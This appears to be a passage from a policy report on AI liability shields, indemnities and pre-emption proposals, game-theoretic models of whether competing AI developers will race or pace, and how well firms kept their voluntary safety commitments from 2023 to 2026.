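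Suppose a firm is about to release a model and can spend *x* billion dollars on care, such as testing and security. The probability of an accident is 0.10e^(-x). It starts at 10 per cent with no spending and falls as spending rises, but each billion achieves less than the one before. If an accident happens, the firm bears a loss of *L* billion dollars. Its expected total cost is

x + 0.10e^(-x)L.

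The firm should spend on care until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. This happens when 0.10e^(-x)L = 1, which gives x = ln(0.1L). If L is below 10, even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, so the firm spends nothing.

Now suppose the accident would do $100 billion of damage to everyone together, and the law decides how much of that the firm pays.

| Loss the firm bears | Spending on care | Accident probability | Expected cost to society |
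|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 1% | $3.3 billion |
| $20 billion | $0.7 billion | 5% | $5.7 billion |
| $5 billion | nothing | 10% | $10 billion |

The last column adds the spending on care to the expected damage. A cap of $5 billion lowers the firm's expected costs by $2.8 billion but raises society's by $6.7 billion. An indemnity covering everything above $5 billion would have the same effect on care, because the firm's own loss would be the same, but taxpayers would bear the remaining cost instead of the victims.

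But an indemnity does not cover damage to a firm's reputation. Suppose an accident would also cost the firm $20 billion in lost customers and staff. With the $5 billion cap in place, the firm has $25 billion at stake, so it spends about $0.9 billion on care and accepts a 4 per cent chance of an accident. That is well below the 10 per cent chance with the cap alone, but still four times the chance under full liability with no reputational loss. If the state paid all the damages, the reputational loss alone would keep the chance at 5 per cent. DuPont's managers, who remembered the label "merchants of death", faced a similar risk to the firm's reputation when they built Hanford under an indemnity.

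Secrecy reduces the damage an accident does to a firm's reputation, because customers may never hear about it. An indemnity for classified work could therefore reduce a firm's caution more than the same indemnity would for a public product.

The model leaves out some things that would change the comparison. It assumes that the firm knows how much safety its money buys, which no frontier developer knows with any precision, and that victims can prove who harmed them and collect. A developer worth $5 billion cannot pay $100 billion in damages, so bankruptcy already caps what small firms pay. A legal cap would make the most difference to large developers, which can afford to pay damages.

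### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

A serious argument for liability protection is that some valuable work will not happen without it. The American swine flu programme is probably the best-known case. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu strain that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The next month President Gerald Ford announced that the government would try to vaccinate the whole population. Four companies began making vaccine, but insurers would not cover them for a campaign of that size, and the companies would not supply the vaccine without insurance.

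Even if the insurers thought the vaccine was safe, some of the tens of millions of people vaccinated would fall ill by coincidence soon after an injection, and the insurers could not easily predict even the cost of defending the resulting lawsuits. Congress ended the standoff in August with a law that required injured people to claim against the United States instead of the manufacturers. The government could still recover the money from a negligent manufacturer.

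Vaccination began in October and stopped in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, but some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies estimated roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. More than 4,000 people filed claims, and the government eventually paid around $90 million.

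The law did what its supporters wanted, since the companies delivered the vaccine and injured people could sue a defendant able to pay. The episode is poor evidence that protection makes manufacturers careless. Trials on a few thousand volunteers would not have revealed a side effect this rare, and negligence could still have cost the companies money. The government itself made the serious mistake, which was deciding to vaccinate everyone at once before the disease had spread. When the state sets the pace, its own care often matters most, and a promise to pay damages may not improve that care much, because officials do not pay the claims themselves and the claims arrive years later.

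### American proposals on AI liability and pre-emption

By December 2026, American politicians and companies had proposed several plans that would change AI developers' legal obligations. Only two of the main plans would directly remove liability for damages.

The first is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use in their work, and its official purpose, according to the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), is to "establish immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers". Lummis denies that it creates blanket immunity. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) stresses that developers would have to publish their models'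 specifications and that professionals would stay responsible for their advice. The immunity excludes recklessness and wilful misconduct, according to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

Illinois bill SB 3444 would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". OpenAI supported the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (Tech Newsday, 2026) lists three kinds of critical harm: the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, the destruction of property worth $1 billion or more, and the use of AI to make a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon.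 A developer would qualify for protection if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

The bill thus reserves its protection for the worst accidents. A developer whose carelessness injured 99 people could owe damages, but it might owe nothing if it injured 100. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was markedly weak and unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, which would require public safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). Illinois lawmakers instead approved a bill that requires yearly outside audits of large developers. State officials would enforce it, and it gives private individuals no right to sue (McDermott, *Illinois advances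 frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

The other plans mostly concern duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 that December. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on the courts and on how much states want the money. It adds no safety duty for developers to replace any that the task force removes.

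Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which dates from July 2026, would create national duties. Its original text would have made those duties a ceiling by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that makes them a floor, so more protective state laws would survive. The full revised text had not appeared when Broadband Breakfast reported this ten days later.

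An earlier draft by the same two sponsors set penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety requirements, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The requirements applied to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so even the smallest of them could have taken in more each day than the maximum fine. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the draft's three-year ban on state rules for AI development would turn its minimum requirements into the maximum.

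Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) writes in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that the government could also block the release of some unsafe models, and that the bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The bill's effect on developers' incentive to be careful will depend largely on whether injured people could sue a developer for breaching the duty, or only the government could enforce it.

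Anthropic's draft bill would allow court-ordered halts only for imminent catastrophes, but it also imposes routine duties. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists model testing, published safety plans, whistleblower protection and regular reviews by outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The bill would override some state laws on the same subjects. Baker Botts does not mention any limit on damages.

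| Proposal | Removes damages | Removes duties | Adds duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Yes, for tools that professionals use | No | Disclosure, as a condition of immunity | No action since June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Yes, for the largest harms | No | Publication, as a condition of immunity | Stalled since May 2026 |
| Executive Order 14365 | Not directly | Tries to remove state duties | No | In force |
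| FRONTIER Act | None reported | State duties in the July text, fewer under the November floor | Yes | Sponsors revising it |
| Senate draft | None reported | State AI laws | Yes | Under negotiation |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported | Some state duties | Yes | Private draft |

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed by then.

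There is a reasonable case for federal pre-emption of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimates that a single national standard would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is extra tax revenue that depends on his own assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI. A stronger argument is that a national duty of care would apply to every developer, so a careful one would not lose business to a careless one in another state. A national minimum that states could exceed would keep most of this benefit. Barring states from going further would make the rules more uniform, but it would also stop states from responding to a danger that Congress had overlooked.

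### What the state can get in return

A state can also attach conditions to protection, which could in principle make firms safer than full liability does. In the example above, a firm that bears the whole $100 billion loss expects to pay $3.3 billion: $2.3 billion for care, plus a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion. It would therefore agree to spend any amount below $3.3 billion on care in exchange for complete immunity. If the state demanded almost that much, the probability of an accident would fall below 0.4 per cent. But if the condition cost only $100 million to meet, the firm would spend only that, and the probability would be about 9 per cent.

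The bargain therefore depends on what the state requires and whether it can check compliance. The Illinois bill required two published documents, which would have cost little compared with serious testing, although its exclusion of recklessness from the protection would have given developers some reason to follow their own protocols. The RISE Act's disclosure rules could help a doctor choose a safer tool, but they would not require the developer to make one. The sums also leave out victims, who would receive nothing under a shield even if better care could have prevented the accident.

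The argument that firms need liability protection before they will supply a product is weaker for AI than it was for the 1976 vaccine. Frontier developers already release models without federal protection, and investors keep funding them, so protection from damages would mainly increase an existing supply. The argument is more convincing for narrow tasks that a government needs and no firm would otherwise accept, such as testing whether a model can help design a pathogen. Congress has used liability protection this way elsewhere, in the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power and in the immunity it gave vaccine makers in 2020.

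Protection might also make firms more honest. Fear of a lawsuit was one reason American officials kept the plutonium injections secret in 1947, and a developer that did not face ruinous damages might report its accidents sooner. But an indemnity could give the state the same motive for secrecy, because the state would now be paying the damages. The standard clause under Public Law 85-804 lets the government direct the defence of any claim, and the government, unlike a company, can also classify the evidence.

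The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would also have let a developer satisfy the publication requirements by signing an agreement with a federal agency that met certain standards. A company in a national AI programme might have gained its immunity this way. If the agreement had been as confidential as the framework for federal vetting of new models, the people who had lost the right to sue could not have found out what the company had promised in exchange.

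## Models of whether competing firms will slow down together

Liability rules affect what a firm loses if its own AI system causes an accident. A firm that delays may also lose its lead to rivals that press ahead, and still suffer from any disaster they cause. Several researchers have modelled this problem mathematically. Their models help to show when firms can slow down together and how a state could make that easier or harder, though they cannot predict what a particular company will do.

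### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, so e measures the enmity between teams.

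Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain equals the loss when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team gains by changing its own choice alone.

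Adding teams lowers s. Each team becomes less likely to win at its current safety level, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
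| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

The finding that knowledge about rivals is dangerous also has limits. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that teams may cut corners to get ahead if they learn they are close together, but may compete less if they learn the gap is wide. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the slightest advantage decides the race, which makes the incentive to cut corners as strong as possible. If luck matters more, letting teams know each other's progress can be safer than secrecy.

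### More firms, and firms that race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

They also find a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they would, on average, lose by achieving AGI. With fewer firms, each expects to gain from achieving it. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Wioletta Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while building it as fast as they can. It also gives them a selfish reason to want regulation, since a common rule would relieve the pressure on all of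 them. Executives who call for a slower pace may therefore be protecting their own interests, as some suspect, but that would not necessarily make the rules a bad idea.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion from similar reasoning. If a catastrophe would harm both rivals equally whichever of them caused it, the danger does not affect their choice between going first and going second, which leaves only the fear of being overtaken. This conclusion assumes that one firm's restraint does little to reduce the danger it faces.

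Competition has other effects when accidents are smaller. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, excludes catastrophic risks and studies firms that build products on another company's model and lose money when the product gives toxic or unqualified answers. Competition generally makes these firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, although the company that supplies the model may invest too little. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause premature release, but can also make firms wait to learn from a rival's experience. This kind of waiting requires an early accident that everyone survives.

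### When pacing can last

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Later that month Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when two firms that cared only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, their firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other.

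Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any moment, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The rate at which disasters occur (the hazard) then either stays constant or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

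A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), so its profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Both discount future profit at rate r.

Now suppose the firms are level, exactly on the safety threshold, and each earns a profit of 1. If both pace, they advance at speed g without risk. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β), so the present value of each firm is

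1 / [r − g(α − β)].

If both race, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but the hazard λ acts like an additional discount rate. Each firm is then worth

1 / [r − (α − β) + λ].

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when its denominator is no larger, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow from speed 1 to speed g. Level firms therefore prefer to pace together if the danger they avoid is at least as large as the growth they lose. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same condition applies to the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

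Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½. Joint pacing is then worth 0.40 to each firm, and the firms prefer it if the effective hazard is at least 0.5.

Firms that both prefer pacing to racing may still not pace. In this example, they share that preference when the effective hazard is above 0.5, which is also the lower cut-off for a pacing equilibrium. Below 0.5, pacing cannot last, because either firm could abandon it and be sure of doing at least as well as under joint racing. Above 0.5, pacing can last if each firm expects a departure to start a race. But racing can also last until the effective hazard exceeds a higher cut-off, (1 − g)α, which is 1 here.

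The higher cut-off comes from the case of a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows alone, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If the rival slowed too, the leader would regain (1 − g)β of that, because the rival would take less business from it. The danger must therefore be greater for a firm to slow down alone than for joint pacing to be worthwhile.

| Effective hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last |
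|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.34 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.31 | Pacing |

At 0.9 both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down itself. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead that paces while its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing. They calculate that it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. This small loss is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race if it expects its rival to.

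These numbers only illustrate the algebra. At ordinary interest rates, a discount rate of 3 per unit of time means that one unit lasts decades, so a hazard of 0.9 is not an annual risk from AI.

The general results are more useful. A higher hazard and faster progress in safety both favour pacing. Patience also favours it if the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages. Firms that are already far above the threshold race even in the equilibrium that supports pacing, because a pause would mean a long wait while existing models remain dangerous. Firms may therefore break an agreement that they would have kept if it had come earlier.

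### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see how capable its rival is, but real companies develop models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay L between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly races for that long builds a lead of (1 − g)L, and its rival retaliates too late to take the lead away.

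With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the numbers above, joint pacing is possible in their equations only if the delay is at most about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. With a hazard of 1 or above, joint pacing can survive any delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that expects to get away with it.

They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists that work inside a company and track its unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals could be dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to a rival's choice. Such knowledge is more valuable when firms have an agreement to protect and enough time to respond if a rival breaks it.

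In this version of the model, a capability creates no danger until the firm deploys it. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test environment, makes that doubtful. If hidden models can cause a disaster before deployment, secret racing is more dangerous for the firm too, which might discourage some of it. But society would face the danger before anyone outside the firm knew about it.

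### How much a common rule could change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between a race and a common rule. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. More capable models are more dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger at every later stage.

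A firm accepts another month of delay only if it avoids enough danger. Under a common rule, the industry weighs the whole reduction in cumulative hazard against a monthly discount rate r. For one of N racing firms, the reduction has to be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The first term includes N because each firm counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. In the second term, π is the size of the commercial prize relative to everything the firms have at stake, and κ measures how much finishing earlier improves a firm's odds of winning it. With three firms, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, a racing firm will delay by a month only if this removes at least about 8.3 per cent of the hazard, compared with 0.25 per cent under the common rule.

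| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two firms race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five firms race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three firms, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

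Progress continues even with a research share of 0.06 per cent because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which means it grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months. Governments might not accept a delay that long, and limiting it to a year would remove much of the benefit.

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The figures of 18 months and 75 per cent for the race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing firms spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ so that they would choose that share. The first row of the table is therefore an assumption, and the other rows are the model's results.

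A common rule still greatly reduces the risk when the model's assumptions change. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, the rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. If the race lasts 36 months, the rule stretches it to 84 and lowers the risk to about 4 per cent. Gan's claim that the commercial contest causes most of the excess risk is less secure. Removing the contest before the other cause, each firm's neglect of the danger to its rivals, closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but removing it afterwards closes only 39 per cent. With the lower starting risk, the average of these two measures falls from 65 to 44 per cent.

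The calibration also fails if the race takes less than about 13 months or full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, because no value of κ then makes firms settle on a 50 per cent research share. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan replies that those are overall estimates, and that the risk would be higher if firms developed AI at full speed. He also assumes that safety knowledge grows during a delay. Without such growth, slower development would only prolong the danger, and a common rule would not slow anyone down.

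### One firm's restraint and the White House Accord

If one of the three firms in Gan's model alone reduces its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is only 27 per cent of the reduction the same limit achieves when it binds every firm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals should slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment. But in Gan's model the response depends on the size of the prize, and with a smaller prize rivals could speed up after one firm makes a modest cut.

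Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord and its outside audits. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race. If the audits led every firm to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the risk of racing would fall from 75.0 to 53.6 per cent. Firms would offset part of the added safety by going faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent. A common rule with the same safety share would cut the risk to 4.1 per cent.

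A fall of 21 percentage points would still be a large benefit from an agreement without penalties, although the Accord doesn't require a particular safety share. Gan also does not model how well the audits work or what rivals might learn from them. His firms choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks an agreement. This helps explain why he expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that one can last. Audits could support such a pledge if they showed each firm how fast its rivals were moving, but the auditors report within each company, so rivals may learn very little from them.

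### What state involvement would do in these models

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider public investment and a public AI project. The other papers do not model a state that supports or protects a particular developer, so most of what follows is inference from their equations. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's example with a constant hazard of 0.9, where both racing and pacing can last.

| State action | Change in the example | Effect on joint pacing |
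|---|---|---|
| None | None | Can last, but so can racing |
| Reward for one firm's progress | That firm's α rises from 2 to 3 | Breaks down |
| Rescue worth half a firm's value after a disaster | Effective hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.45 | Breaks down |
| Secret project that behaves like a rival firm | Progress stays hidden for longer than 0.61 | Breaks down |
| Public safety research | g rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | Can last, and racing cannot |

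The effect of subsidising the leading firm depends on what the state pays for. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development costs nothing, so a fixed grant would not change a firm's speed. A contract that paid more for a more capable model would raise α. In the example, the subsidised firm would be worth 0.53 if both firms raced and 0.50 if both paced, so it would abandon pacing. Their theorem for unequal firms requires each firm to prefer pacing, so one such firm is enough to end the arrangement. A government contract reserved for the winner would also enlarge the prize in Gan's model. He finds that tripling the prize raises research to its 95 per cent limit and the risk to 81 per cent.

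A subsidy that widens the leader's lead could instead make the leader more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. Aschenbrenner's argument about spending a lead on safety depends on the same effect. Giving the same money to the second-place firm would narrow the gap and make the leader less careful.

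Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their own profits in a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also bore some of society's losses. Liability for damages would make them do so. An ordinary indemnity would cancel that effect, returning firms to the conditions in Fudenberg and Koh's example without making those conditions worse. A promise to rescue the firm itself would be more harmful, because it would reduce the loss that makes pacing worthwhile.

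With Gan's numbers, the risk would be 33 per cent instead of 75 if each firm took into account all the danger from its own research while still competing for the prize. Liability for other firms' losses could in principle produce this result, and an indemnity would prevent it. But a firm destroyed by a catastrophe could not pay, so the liability would have to operate beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

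A private firm that suspected the state of racing in secret would be in the same position as a firm facing a very long deployment delay. In the example, it would give up pacing unless the hazard were at least 1. A secret state project would also add a competitor, and in Gan's model a fourth racing firm is enough to push research to its limit.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project could instead improve the outcome, and encourage private firms to be more cautious, if it put safety before speed. Firms can respond this way only if they know about the project and believe it is careful, so secrecy would probably remove this benefit even if the project were careful. Gan describes the opposite case, in which all firms publish their capability findings immediately. No firm can then get ahead, and the industry slows to the pace set by the common rule. He adds that in practice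 firms would publish with delays, and that publication would also help foreign rivals.

Publicly funded safety research that helped every developer would raise g. An increase from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower the two cut-offs in the example from 0.5 and 1 to 0.3 and 0.6, so a hazard of 0.9 would rule out permanent racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in general, faster safety progress favours pacing. In Gan's model, racing firms respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. Safety funding helps in both models, but it can lead to a joint slowdown only in Fudenberg and Koh's.

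According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend more on safety as well as speed. When there are many, extra money makes the race more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining support for developers with limits on their number. A state that funded new entrants to promote competition would instead increase that number.

How much force a state would need to make firms follow a common rule depends on the level of danger. If racing and pacing are both stable, each firm is content to pace as long as it expects the other to, so the state might only have to set a starting date and make each firm's progress visible. If firms judge the danger to be low, they would always gain by breaking the rule, and the state would have to keep monitoring them and punishing violations indefinitely.

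The state would also have to choose the speed. Gan's common rule maximises the firms' combined value without counting the benefits to customers or the losses to everyone else, so it is not a recommendation for public policy. Firms under equal limits would also still compete for the prize, and one that secretly exceeded its limit would improve its odds of winning.

The rule would also have to cover the state's own project. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable developer. If every private firm paced while an exempt government laboratory raced ahead from the same starting point, the probability of disaster would be the same as if every developer had raced.

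## American AI firms' voluntary safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Real developers, unlike the firms in these models, have made public promises about safety, some of them long enough ago that we can check whether the developers kept them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments at the White House. *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (Associated Press, 2023) reports that officials wanted to ensure AI products were safe before release. The companies promised to let staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to share what they learned with governments and each other. They also promised to guard their model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and publish what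 their models could and could not do. The last two commitments were to do research on risks to society and to pursue projects in areas such as medicine and climate change.

The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. A company with weaker models could therefore sign without taking on any obligations until it caught up. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. Apple signed in July 2024.

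Nobody had the job of checking compliance with the commitments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. President Joe Biden signed the order that autumn, but Congress passed no general law on frontier AI. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". The companies' commitments survived because they had never depended on the order.

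### How well the companies kept their word

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

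The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Scores also varied widely between promises.

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Firms without such models mostly got full marks by default; the eight with them averaged 84% |
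| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight firms scored nothing |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven firms scored nothing |
| Share information with government (one indicator) | 13% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored |

The figure for model weights comes from the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores described there fit only the abstract's lower figure.

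All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models, but none showed that it was helping citizens understand the technology. This suggests that companies mostly do what they already have a commercial reason to do. The low score for protecting model weights could have another explanation, since companies may keep their security arrangements private to avoid helping thieves.

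The scores measure disclosure, so a company could keep a promise privately and still score zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The commitments' vague wording also made scoring difficult, and the two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the cases. They gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse.

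The study also has no baseline from before July 2023. The first seven signatories scored higher than later ones, but Wang and colleagues think this is because their practices already matched the commitments better. The White House certainly got the companies to make the promises, but there is much less evidence that it changed their behaviour.

### Seoul and the companies' own policies

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. This made the commitments more demanding than those of 2023, which had included no promise to stop. However,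 each company set its own limit and could change it later.

The promise to publish had a visible effect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to new models that year because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is probably the best evidence that company policies change what companies do, since testing for a named danger led to stronger protection, although the companies still released the models.

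Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained firm commitments to halt work or withhold a model if the required safeguards were missing. He criticises each policy for covering only the company's own models and giving little idea of how it would react to a crisis elsewhere. He cites experiments in which people have to contribute jointly to avoid a disaster, and cooperation collapses when they don't know where the danger begins. He proposes a public registry, which does not currently exist, where developers, cloud companies and agencies would file advance plans for what they would do if a given event occurred. Governments could reward good plans with contracts or computing power.

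### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required the company to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. Mengesha notes that the policy later allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them. He calls this a relaxation of the company's commitments, though he thinks it is better to publish such a condition than to leave it unspoken.

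Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped its general pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

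This is a reasonable argument about a pause by one company, which in Gan's model does much less good than a common rule. But under the new condition, the pledge lapses in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A company can decide for itself whether its lead is significant, and outsiders can hardly check. The Seoul text has no exception for a signatory without a lead. Still, the change would be hard to call a breach, because Anthropic itself defines the risks it considers intolerable.

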